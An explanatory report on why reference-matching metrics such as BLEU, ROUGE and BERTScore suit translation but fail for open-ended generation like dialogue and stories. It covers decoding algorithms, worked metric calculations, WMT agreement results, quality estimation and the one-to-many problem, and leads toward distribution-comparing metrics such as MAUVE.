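# Evaluating open-ended text generation: why matching reference texts fails, and how MAUVE compares distributions instead

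## Writing tasks with one target and writing tasks with many

Open-ended text generation is the automatic production of text for tasks that have many different good outputs, such as continuing a story from its first paragraph or replying to small talk. Such text is harder to evaluate than a translation, for which evaluation works fairly well. An English sentence determines most of what its German translation must say, so a bilingual person can write a good translation in advance, and developers can compare a program's attempt with it. A human-written output that serves as the standard for one particular input is called a *reference*. A story opening determines very little of what follows, so two writers may continue it equally well with different characters and endings. Similarity to either continuation is therefore weak evidence of quality.

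In this report, a *target-oriented task* is one, such as translation, whose input determines most of what a correct output must say. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these tasks directed generation and describe the output as a constrained transformation of the input. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) call them targeted tasks in *MAUVE*, the paper that introduced the metric of that name for open-ended text.

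### A difference of degree

Even translation has no single right answer. Zettlemoyer (2026), in *Natural Language Generation*, a lecture at the University of Washington, gives three acceptable English versions of one Korean New Year greeting, among them "Happy new year!" and "Have a prosperous new year!", which differ in wording but barely in meaning. Replies to "Hey, how are you doing?" can vary more, since a friend might say "Good, you?", announce exciting news or complain about homework. The lecture lists no sample outputs for a story about three little pigs because there are too many. Zettlemoyer arranges the common tasks along a spectrum from translation through summarization, task-driven dialogue (such as booking a table) and chit-chat to storytelling.

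Classifying tasks near the middle of the spectrum is a matter of judgement. A summary must stay faithful to its source, but its writer chooses which points to keep. Holtzman and colleagues group summarization with translation as directed generation, and say goal-oriented dialogue may fall in between.

Entropy is one way to make the spectrum precise. It measures how widely probability spreads over the possible outputs: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. The entropy would be 0 bits if everybody gave the same reply and 3 bits if people chose evenly among eight replies. But nobody can list every story a person might write, let alone attach a probability to each.

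In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's outputs for the same input differ. They used four English-language datasets with at least five human-written outputs per input: translations into German, simplified sentences, stories written from a prompt, and replies in a conversation. For pairs of outputs from the same input, they computed separate distances for the words used, the grammatical categories of those words, and meaning.

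The distance in meaning is calculated from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a language model uses to represent a word or a whole text. The numbers act as coordinates, and training places items with similar meanings near one another. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "sweet" lies closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried" or "soup". A program can therefore estimate how similar two texts are by measuring the distance between their embeddings, even if the texts share no words. The quality of the estimate depends on the model that produced the embeddings.

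On all three measures, people varied little when they translated or simplified, and most when they replied in a conversation. The grammar of stories was about as uniform as that of translations, but their vocabulary and meaning varied almost as much as those of dialogue. This reverses the order of the last two tasks in Zettlemoyer's spectrum, but the way the data was collected may explain it. The story writers posted on a Reddit forum where they could read one another's work, while the dialogue annotators each wrote several replies and could deliberately make them different. The gap between translation and the open tasks is a more reliable finding.

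Giulianelli and colleagues also offer a reason for the gap. People's outputs differ because they choose different things to say and because they say the same thing in different words. Translators choose their words but have almost no choice about what to say, whereas people in a conversation choose both.

A good deal of what people ask chatbots for lies toward the open end. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered a collection of real chatbot conversations down to short English requests and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort them. They ended up with 26,070 requests that admit several valid answers and 8,817 that admit one, or roughly three to one. The ratio is rough, since a model did the sorting and longer requests were out of scope. The open-ended group is also broader than fiction: creative content was the largest category, at 58.0%, but 23.6% of the requests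 asked for a concept to be explained, where the facts still constrain the answer. (A request could fall into more than one category.)

### A language model as a distribution over texts

For a given writing task, people produce a range of texts, and so does a machine. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with a toy vocabulary of four words, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models choose among tens of thousands of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a program picks one word, adds it to the text, runs the model again to get new probabilities, and repeats.

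The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Suppose the program picks "all", which has a probability of 0.44, and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all your" has 0.44 × 0.17, or about 0.07. A model that only predicts the next word therefore defines a probability for every possible text.

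Something still has to do the picking, and that is the job of the *decoding algorithm*. Three such rules matter most for what follows.

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable next word, so the same opening leads to the same text. After "So long and thanks for", it picks "all" every time.

*Ancestral sampling*, also called pure sampling, draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities. In a hundred draws, it would pick "all" about 44 times and "that" about 8 times.

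*Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, also draws at random, but only from the top of the list. The user sets a threshold p, and the algorithm keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "all" and "the" add up to only 0.77, so the algorithm also keeps "your", which brings the total to 0.92. It discards "that" and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.92 so that they again add up to 1.

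| Next word | Greedy decoding | Ancestral sampling | Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| the | 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| your | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| that | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The language model is the same in all three columns, but the probability of generating "So long and thanks for that" is 8% under ancestral sampling and zero under the other two decoding algorithms. For this reason, Pillutla and colleagues define the *model distribution*, written Q, for the language model and the decoding algorithm together. Q gives the probability that this combined system produces each possible text.

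Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, the opening of an invented news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They first decoded with beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that keeps several partial texts while it looks for the most probable complete text. The output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Ancestral sampling produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and TV reporters.

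Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises with each repetition, so an algorithm that favors high-probability text becomes less and less likely to leave a loop. Ancestral sampling fails because of the long tail of unlikely words. Each of these tens of thousands of words has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to derail a passage, and the model must then continue from its own odd choice. Nucleus sampling cuts off that tail. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical explanation of why this helps in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding words below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

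The right decoding algorithm depends on how open-ended the task is. Jurafsky and Martin note that beam search, which looks for the most probable text, works well for translation, where the source sentence tightly constrains the output, but that people prefer text from sampling methods in most other tasks.

The counterpart of Q is the *human distribution*, P, which gives the probability that people produce each possible text in a given domain, such as news articles or short stories. Nobody has a formula for P, so researchers know it only through samples, which are the texts people have written. A reference is one such sample, drawn for one particular input. Researchers can infer a lot about other possible translations from a single sample, because nearly all of them carry the same message, but they can infer little about other possible stories from a single story.

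### Automatic metrics and how researchers check them

The most direct way to find out whether a system writes well is to have people read its output, but this is slow and costs money. For the MAUVE study, Pillutla and colleagues compared text from people and from eight combinations of model and decoding algorithm. These nine sources make 36 pairs, and 90 judgements per pair at 40 cents each cost about $1,300 for one kind of text. A developer who tests a new version every day can't repeat that each time.

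An *automatic metric* scores a system's output by calculation, in place of a human reader. BLEU, for instance, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with reference translations. A newer option is the *LLM judge*, a language model that developers ask to rate texts or choose between them. Jurafsky and Martin observe that LLM judges have partly replaced older metrics, which remain useful because they need little computation.

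A metric is useful only if its scores agree with human judgments, so researchers compare the two, usually on the same set of systems. To collect the human judgments, they often start by showing a reader one prompt and two continuations and asking which continuation is better. Many people find this easier than scoring a text out of ten, but it produces pairwise results instead of a ranking.

A *Bradley–Terry model* turns those results into one score per system. It assumes that each system i has a strength wᵢ, and that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

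log [ Pr(i beats j) / Pr(j beats i) ] = wᵢ − wⱼ

The fraction is the odds that readers prefer i to j, and the logarithm is natural. When two systems have equal strengths, readers are equally likely to choose either. When the strengths differ by 1, readers choose the stronger system about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Because the model gives each system a single strength, it can't represent a cycle in which readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

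Suppose, as an invented example, that readers compare four systems and the fitted strengths are 1.2 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and −1.8 for D. Two automatic metrics, X and Y, score the same systems:

| System | Strength from readers (rank) | Metric X (rank) | Metric Y (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 (1) | 0.71 (2) | 0.64 (2) |
| B | 0.5 (2) | 0.78 (1) | 0.60 (3) |
| C | 0.1 (3) | 0.55 (3) | 0.52 (4) |
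| D | −1.8 (4) | 0.20 (4) | 0.90 (1) |

The *Spearman rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1, for identical rankings, to −1, for exactly opposite ones. With n systems and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Metric X swaps A and B and gets the rest right. Its differences are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Metric Y puts A, B and C in the right order, but places the system that readers liked least at the top. Its squared differences are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. One bad misplacement outweighs three correct comparisons.

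A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when it comes from only four systems. Four systems have 24 possible orderings, and four of those score 0.8 or higher, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would do at least as well as X one time in six. The correlation also ignores how far apart the systems are. Readers would pick B over C only about 60% of the time and C over D about 87% of the time, yet a metric that swapped either pair would lose the same 0.2.

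The human ranking is not a fixed standard either. Zettlemoyer warns that people judge inconsistently, and advises against comparing human scores across studies, even when the studies claim to rate the same quality. The ranking also depends on which question people are asked. *Mauve*, the slides of a seminar talk on the metric (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), lists three separate questions: which text is more human-like, which is more interesting, and which is more sensible. A metric may track one of the resulting rankings better than the others.

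These checks can show whether a metric works, but designing one first requires deciding what to compare the machine's text with. For translation, a reference text is an obvious choice. For a story, the reference is only one of the many texts a person might have written, and a system can write well without producing anything similar. Evaluating stories therefore requires something other than a single reference for comparison.

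## How reference matching works and why it suits translation

A *reference-based metric* scores an output by how closely it resembles one or more references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced the best-known example, BLEU, in 2002. It counts the *n-grams*, or sequences of n consecutive words, that the output shares with the references. For example, "on Monday" is a 2-gram, and "the meeting on Monday" is a 4-gram.

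### BLEU by hand

Suppose a program translates the German sentence "Das Treffen am Montag wurde wegen des Sturms abgesagt", and a human translator has written a reference:

- Output: the meeting on Monday was canceled because of the storm
- Reference 1: because of the storm they called off the meeting on Monday

Both are good translations. BLEU starts with *precision*, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Eight of the output's ten words occur in the reference (all but "was" and "canceled"), so the 1-gram precision is 8/10.

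Counting every match would reward repetition. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output that repeats "the" seven times, with "The cat is on the mat" as the reference. All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision would be perfect. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7. Clipping changes nothing in the storm example, because the output and the reference both contain "the" twice.

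BLEU repeats the count for sequences of two, three and four words. Single-word matches show whether the output has the right vocabulary, and longer matches also depend on word order.

| Length of n-gram | N-grams in the output | Matches with reference 1 | Matches with references 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The next step combines the four precisions into a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product:

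(8/10 × 6/9 × 4/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.525

Precision drops steeply as the sequences get longer, so in an ordinary average the large 1-gram value would far outweigh the small 4-gram value. In a geometric mean, halving any one of the four values has the same effect.

Precision also doesn't measure what an output leaves out. "Because of the storm" would have perfect precision at all four lengths, although it omits the meeting. BLEU corrects for this with a *brevity penalty*. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For "because of the storm", with 4 words against 11, it is e^(−1.75), or about 0.17. For the full output, with 10 words, it is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Its final score is 0.905 × 0.525 ≈ 0.48, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and report as 48.

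Now suppose a second translator adds another reference:

- Reference 2: the meeting on Monday was canceled due to the storm

An n-gram now counts as a match if it occurs in either reference, and its matches are clipped at its highest count in any single reference. BLEU bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length to the output. That reference has 10 words, so there is no longer a penalty. The score is (10/10 × 8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7)^(1/4), or about 0.79.

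The output is the same, but its score has risen from 0.48 to 0.79. Papineni and colleagues observed this effect with a professional translator, who scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four on about 500 sentences. A BLEU score therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing systems on the same test set with the same references.

ROUGE, which Lin (2004) designed for summaries, uses the same kind of count but divides by the number of n-grams in the reference. This measures *recall*, the share of the reference that the output covers, which matters for summaries because they can fail by leaving out important points. In the storm example, six of the ten 2-grams in reference 1 occur in the output, so the 2-gram score is 0.60. A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

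### Matching meaning instead of words

Shared words are an unreliable sign of shared meaning. Here are two more translations of the German sentence, scored against both references:

| Output | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| the meeting on Tuesday was canceled because of the storm | No, wrong day | 0.42 |
| the storm led to the cancellation of the session on Monday | Yes | 0 |

The correct paraphrase shares no three- or four-word sequence with either reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. (Software that scores single sentences often replaces the zeros with small positive numbers.) The wrong translation scores far better because it contains most of the expected phrasing.

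The metric chrF partly fixes this problem by comparing sequences of characters. It gives "cancellation" partial credit when the reference has "canceled", since both begin with "cancel", but it gives "session" almost no credit when the reference has "meeting".

BERTScore compares embeddings instead. A language model assigns an embedding to each token in the output and the reference, and the embedding depends on the sentence around the token, so "bank" gets different numbers beside a river and beside a loan. The metric then computes the *cosine similarity* of every output token with every reference token. This number is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Take "meeting canceled" as the output and "session called off" as the reference, with invented similarities:

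| | session | called | off |
|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| canceled | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Precision is the average of each output token's best match, (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. Recall is the average of each reference token's best match, (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.73. The score usually reported is F1, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.77. BLEU would count no matches. But because "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar embeddings, the wrong day may lower the embedding-based score only slightly.

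COMET is a *learned metric*, a model trained to predict human ratings, whereas BERTScore uses a formula fixed in advance. Each of COMET's training examples contains a source sentence, a translation, a reference and a human score for the translation. The model computes an embedding for each of the three texts and combines the embeddings into one number, and training adjusts the model until that number is close to the human score. The widely used version COMET-22 was trained mainly on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Because COMET also takes the source as input, it can in principle give a high score to a correct translation that differs from the reference. It may be less accurate for languages and kinds of text that are rare in its training data.

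### Why matching works for translation

Reference matching assumes that a better output will look more like the reference. This is plausible in translation because the source sentence determines what the output should say. Any correct translation of the storm sentence must mention a meeting, Monday, a cancellation and a storm, and English has only a few common ways to express each. Good translations therefore tend to overlap, whereas two good replies in a conversation may have no content in common.

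Translations still differ in wording, so a system may lose points on one sentence because it wrote "canceled" where the translator wrote "called off". Over hundreds of sentences, these chance differences largely average out. Suppose they typically move the score of a single sentence by 20 points in either direction. Over 400 independent sentences, they typically move the average by only 20/√400, or 1 point. BLEU also adds up the matches from all sentences before it computes any precision, so one sentence without a shared 4-gram can't bring the whole score to zero.

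Averaging removes only random differences. If a system consistently translates more freely than the person who wrote the references, it loses points throughout the test set, and a larger test set won't correct this.

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on translations from Chinese by three commercial systems and two people. BLEU's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten English speakers. But that correlation was calculated from only five sets of translations, and the gap between people and the machines of 2002 was easy to detect.

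### Agreement with human ratings today

WMT provides much larger tests through its yearly *shared tasks*, in which many teams work on the same data. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for most pairs. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 pairs. For most pairs, human annotators marked the errors in each translation and then rated it from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 "good".

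Lavie and colleagues measured agreement with these ratings at two levels. At the system level, they checked whether a metric and the annotators reached the same conclusion, with similar statistical confidence, about which of two translation systems was better. At the passage level, they checked whether the metric and the annotators agreed on which of two translations of the same passage was better, or that the two were tied. A score of 1 means perfect agreement in both cases. These are the averages for the 14 pairs with references:

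| Metric | Compares the translation with | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as LLM judge | source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

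The two LLM judges were best at comparing whole systems but did worse than BLEU on single passages. BLEU did far better on systems than on passages, as expected from the argument about averaging.

COMET's poor result was surprising because learned metrics had beaten word matching in other recent years. This was partly because some developers had used automatic metrics to train their translation systems, which had therefore learned to produce text that scored highly on those metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been trained this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any role in its training. The test passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years and covered more languages, and Lavie and colleagues say the result needs further analysis.

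Small differences between two systems' BLEU scores also mean little. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a gap of 3.0 points on the 100-point scale gives 80% confidence that human ratings would also show a significant difference between the systems.

By 2026 the LLM judges did better than the other metrics at both the system level and the passage level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces that year's official WMT results for eight language directions. At the system level, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.920, both without a reference. chrF scored 0.890, a BLEU variant that works on pieces of words scored 0.885, COMET-22 scored 0.862 and BERTScore scored 0.858. For single passages, WMT now measured how well differences in a metric's scores correlated with differences in the human scores. The two LLM judges reached about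 0.74, COMET-22 0.61, chrF 0.60 and BERTScore 0.50.

The numbers from the two years are not comparable, because the languages, the passage-level measure and the references all changed. WMT (2026) supplied references that people had made by correcting machine translations or that a program had selected from machine output, so matching metrics in 2026 measured resemblance to texts that began as machine translations.

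It would be unreasonable to expect perfect agreement with a single rating, because people disagree about individual translations. The Tencent team asked ten annotators with English degrees to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. For a typical translation, the standard deviation of the ten scores was about 16 points.

### When the reference misleads

A matching metric can be no better than its reference, and professional references are sometimes worse than the machine translations they are used to judge. At WMT25, annotators rated the human references on the same terms as the systems. The reference ranked first, with no ties, for translations from English into Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into English. It ranked between 9th and 11th out of 19 from English into Russian, between 11th and 13th from English into Chinese, and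 between 9th and 12th out of 21 from Czech into German.

Lavie and colleagues compared how well each metric agreed with people in these two groups. With weak references, BLEU's system-level agreement was 0.151 lower and BERTScore's was 0.148 lower. COMET-22's, which also uses the source, was only 0.043 lower. Several LLM judges that use no reference agreed with people more in the group with weak references, by up to 0.201. Reference quality can't explain this, so the two groups must differ in other ways, such as how well the models know the languages. The comparison supports the claim that weak references hurt matching metrics most, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

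The problem is likely to grow as translation systems improve, because an excellent translation scored against a mediocre reference loses points wherever its wording is better than the reference's.

The assumption behind reference matching is weaker for literary translation. C. K. Scott Moncrieff published Proust's *À la recherche du temps perdu* in English as *Remembrance of Things Past*, a phrase from a Shakespeare sonnet. Later editions are titled *In Search of Lost Time*, which shares only the word "of" with the earlier title. The later title is more literal, while the earlier one tries to recreate a literary effect. A translator of a poem may also have to choose between its rhyme and its exact meaning, so two admired versions can differ in meaning as well as wording. One reference then represents only one set of artistic choices. Literary translation is therefore closer to the open-ended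 tasks than the translation of news or software menus is, although the original still determines the plot and characters.

### Quality estimation: scoring without a reference

*Quality estimation* scores a translation against its source text, without a reference. It was originally useful because a person who needs a new text translated has no reference for it. COMETKiwi is the quality estimation counterpart of COMET, trained on the same human ratings but without the references. An LLM judge that receives only the source and the translation also does quality estimation.

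Running the same metric with and without a reference is the clearest way to find out what the reference adds. Two families of metrics at WMT25 allow this comparison on the pairs that had references: TASER, an LLM judge based on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and MetricX-25, a learned metric from Google.

| Metric | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|
| TASER with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
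| TASER without reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | 0.681 | 0.524 |

The reference helped in all four comparisons, but the gains were small. A reference is therefore helpful but not essential for evaluating translation, provided that the scorer understands both languages well. The source already contains the message the translation must convey, and a human reference restates that message in the target language. BLEU needs the restatement because it can only compare words within one language.

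Open models smaller than the largest commercial ones can also work as scorers. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters for quality estimation and found that they agreed with people at the system level better than traditional neural metrics did.

Quality estimation fails in ways that a reference would help prevent. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had to create references for the ten WMT26 language pairs that had no human-made ones. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. A program then kept the candidate with the best average rank under two quality estimation metrics.

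A language identification program flagged 154 of the chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms in which it mistook Indonesian for Malay, but the other 145 were mostly fluent text in a related or neighboring language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had scored these texts above correct translations. Comparing them with a human reference in Kazakh would have exposed the error, since a Russian text shares almost no word sequences with it. Kanojia and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting points from candidates the program judged to be in the wrong language.

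It is also hard to tell good translations from excellent ones with quality estimation. Kanojia and colleagues took the translations that annotators at WMT25 had rated best, with an average of 94.2 out of 100, and checked how well three metrics predicted the human scores within this group. The correlation was 0.495 for MetricX-24, an earlier version of Google's metric, 0.166 for xCOMET, a relative of COMET that also marks errors, and only 0.071 for a larger version of COMETKiwi. Correlations always shrink when scores are close together, but developers choosing among strong systems have to compare translations in this range.

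The human evaluation at WMT26 later showed how such errors affected the references. The references were about as good as the best competing systems when the selection program had kept a translation by one of the strongest commercial models, but scored up to 17 points lower when it had preferred another model's output.

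## Why matching fails when many outputs are good

A caller tells an emergency operator that someone has broken into a house. The operator could reply "When was the break-in?", "Was anything stolen?", "Is anyone hurt?" or "I will send someone right away." All four replies are good, but they mean different things and have almost no words in common. The example comes from *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* by Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019). One input has many good outputs, and the reference is only one of them. Researchers call this the *one-to-many problem*.

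Suppose the reference is "When was the break-in?" The table below uses a version of BLEU that ignores punctuation and counts only single words and 2-grams, since replies this short contain few longer sequences. The last reply is an invented bad one.

| Reply | Good reply? | Words in the reference | 2-grams in the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was anything stolen? | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
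| Is anyone hurt? | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| I will send someone right away. | Yes | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| When was the wedding? | No | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.71 |

The three good replies score zero, and the absurd one scores √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. If the reference writer had thought of "Was anything stolen?" first, that reply would have scored 1 and "When was the break-in?" would have scored zero.

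### Why embeddings reduce the problem without removing it

Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore solve part of this problem. "Did the burglars take anything?" means nearly the same as "Was anything stolen?", so it would score well against that reference. These metrics may be enough when the input specifies what to say. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports a test of systems that turn a list of facts or intentions into a line of dialogue. One good sentence scored only 0.07 on BLEU but 0.71 on BLEURT, a learned metric.

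The operator's replies differ in meaning, though, so an accurate embedding model has to place them apart, and a better model would only separate them more clearly. Good replies can even contradict each other. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* by Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests going to the movies. The reference turns the idea down in favor of something active, but a chatbot's reply that agrees and mentions a film about Turing is also sensible.

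*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example from storytelling. The opening is "Jack was at the bar", and in the reference Jack finds a phone and returns it. In one machine-written continuation, Jack drinks too much, passes out and wakes up to find over a hundred dollars missing. In another, Jack gets drunk twice, starts drinking after the bartender tells him to leave, and somehow comes back while the police are on their way. MoverScore, an embedding-based metric, scores the coherent story lower (0.27) than the muddled one (0.35).

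Guan and Huang picked that example to make a point, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in a larger sample in *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space*. Three annotators rated 600 chatbot replies that shared few words with their references, and considered 400 of them good. BERTScore's Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.26 on DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations, and 0.03 on PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) In one case, a person announces a camping trip, the reference reply says it is too cold to camp, and the chatbot calls the trip fun and mentions the beach. The annotators gave the chatbot's reply 4.5 out of 5, while BERTScore, rescaled to the same range, gave it 2.0.

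### Why bland replies score well

When many replies are valid, comparing an output with one chosen at random produces both noise and a systematic error. Developers can average out the noise over thousands of conversations, as they do in translation. Averaging doesn't remove the systematic error, which favors outputs that slightly resemble many valid replies over outputs that closely resemble one.

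Suppose five people answer the question "What did you do yesterday?", and a program always answers "I went to the shop". A reply's score is the share of its words that occur in the reference. The table shows the program's average score against all five human replies, and each person's average score against the other four.

| Reply | Average score |
|---|---|
| I went to the cinema | 0.50 |
| I went to the dentist | 0.50 |
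| I went to a wedding | 0.40 |
| I painted the kitchen | 0.31 |
| My brother came to visit | 0.15 |
| I went to the shop (program) | 0.56 |

The program's reply scores higher than every person's, although it is the dullest of the six. The people's replies average 0.37, and the most distinctive one scores lowest.

The same thing happens with embeddings. Let m be the average of the embeddings of all valid replies, and let V be the average squared distance between a valid reply and m. If the reference r is a random valid reply, the expected squared distance between r and an output with embedding y is

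E‖y − r‖² = ‖y − m‖² + V

V depends only on the task and grows as valid replies become more varied. A system can reduce only the first term, which is zero when its output has exactly the average embedding, m. A new reply from a person is another random draw, so its expected squared distance from m is V, and its expected total is 2V. By this measure, human replies do twice as badly on average as an output with the average embedding. There may be no sentence with exactly that embedding, but a vague sentence is likely to come closer than a specific one.

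Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) measured the effect on real data in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*. They scored each human text against the other human texts for the same input, and scored a machine's text the same way. On a Chinese-to-English translation test, the human texts scored 38.2 BLEU and Google Translate scored 41.8. On photo captions, where the writer can choose what to mention, the human texts scored 19.5 and a captioning model scored 30.3. The machine's advantage was about three times as large on captions as on translation.

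They also searched each dataset's training data for the single sentence that would score best if a system used it for every input. For DailyDialog, the best sentence was "Where do you want to go?". Used as the reply to every test conversation, it had a BLEU score of 3.8, against 4.5 for a standard neural chatbot and 6.2 for the best one. On METEOR, a word-matching metric that also accepts synonyms, it scored 10.9 and the standard chatbot scored 9.7. This is a worst case, since the search used the test references to find the sentence. Still, a useful metric should score a chatbot far above a fixed sentence, and these scores show almost no gap.

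### Checks against human ratings

Liu and colleagues ran an influential early test of matching metrics on dialogue. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of chats where people help each other use the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, two existing replies picked by programs, one reply generated by a neural network, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed poorly with the rest. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and these ratings.

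| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, up to 2-grams | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to 4-grams | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics' correlations on Ubuntu differs significantly from zero. The volunteers agreed with each other almost perfectly, partly because the random lines were easy to spot, but those lines should have made the task easy for the metrics too.

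Even the better Twitter results are doubtful. Only four replies had a 4-gram BLEU score that was more than negligible, so that metric's correlation came from the small numbers the software substitutes for zeros. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", the correlation for 2-gram BLEU fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU scores were also clearly lower for replies whose length differed a lot from the reference's, although the volunteers rated those replies about the same as the others.

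Stories gave similar results. For *OpenMEVA* (2021), Guan, Zhang and colleagues had five models each write 200 five-sentence stories from a first sentence and 200 longer stories, averaging about 230 words, from a prompt. Five crowd workers rated each story. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the ratings was −0.02 for the short stories and −0.05 for the long ones, and BERTScore's was 0.13 and 0.03. UNION, the best metric that used no reference, reached 0.41 and 0.33. Some of the same researchers had developed UNION, but perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, also reached about 0.3 on both sets.

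A 230-word reference story contains far more information than a one-line reply, but the extra information didn't help because it describes one plot in detail and the machine's story has a different plot.

### Do the results hold for current models?

These systems are old. Liu and colleagues tested small neural networks from 2016 or earlier, and the strongest models in OpenMEVA were versions of GPT-2, which often repeated themselves or lost track of the story. Better models don't remove the one-to-many problem, because it comes from the task. But they could change how well the metrics correlate with human ratings, because readers no longer judge fluent stories mainly by their mistakes.

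Recent studies of machine-written stories often leave out metrics that compare a text with a reference. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people rate 100 human stories from a Reddit forum and 100 stories by five recent models, without telling them which were which. They also tested seven automatic metrics that use no reference, and nearly all the correlations with the human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. So dropping the reference does not by itself produce a good metric.

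Weak references are already a problem in translation and may now be one for stories too. The human stories averaged 3.16 out of 5 for overall creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The machine stories were rated significantly more elaborate and authentic. OpenMEVA used a human story as a quality check, rejecting the work of any rater who gave it fewer than four points out of five. That check would be hard to justify now, because an ordinary human story may be no better than the machine stories being rated.

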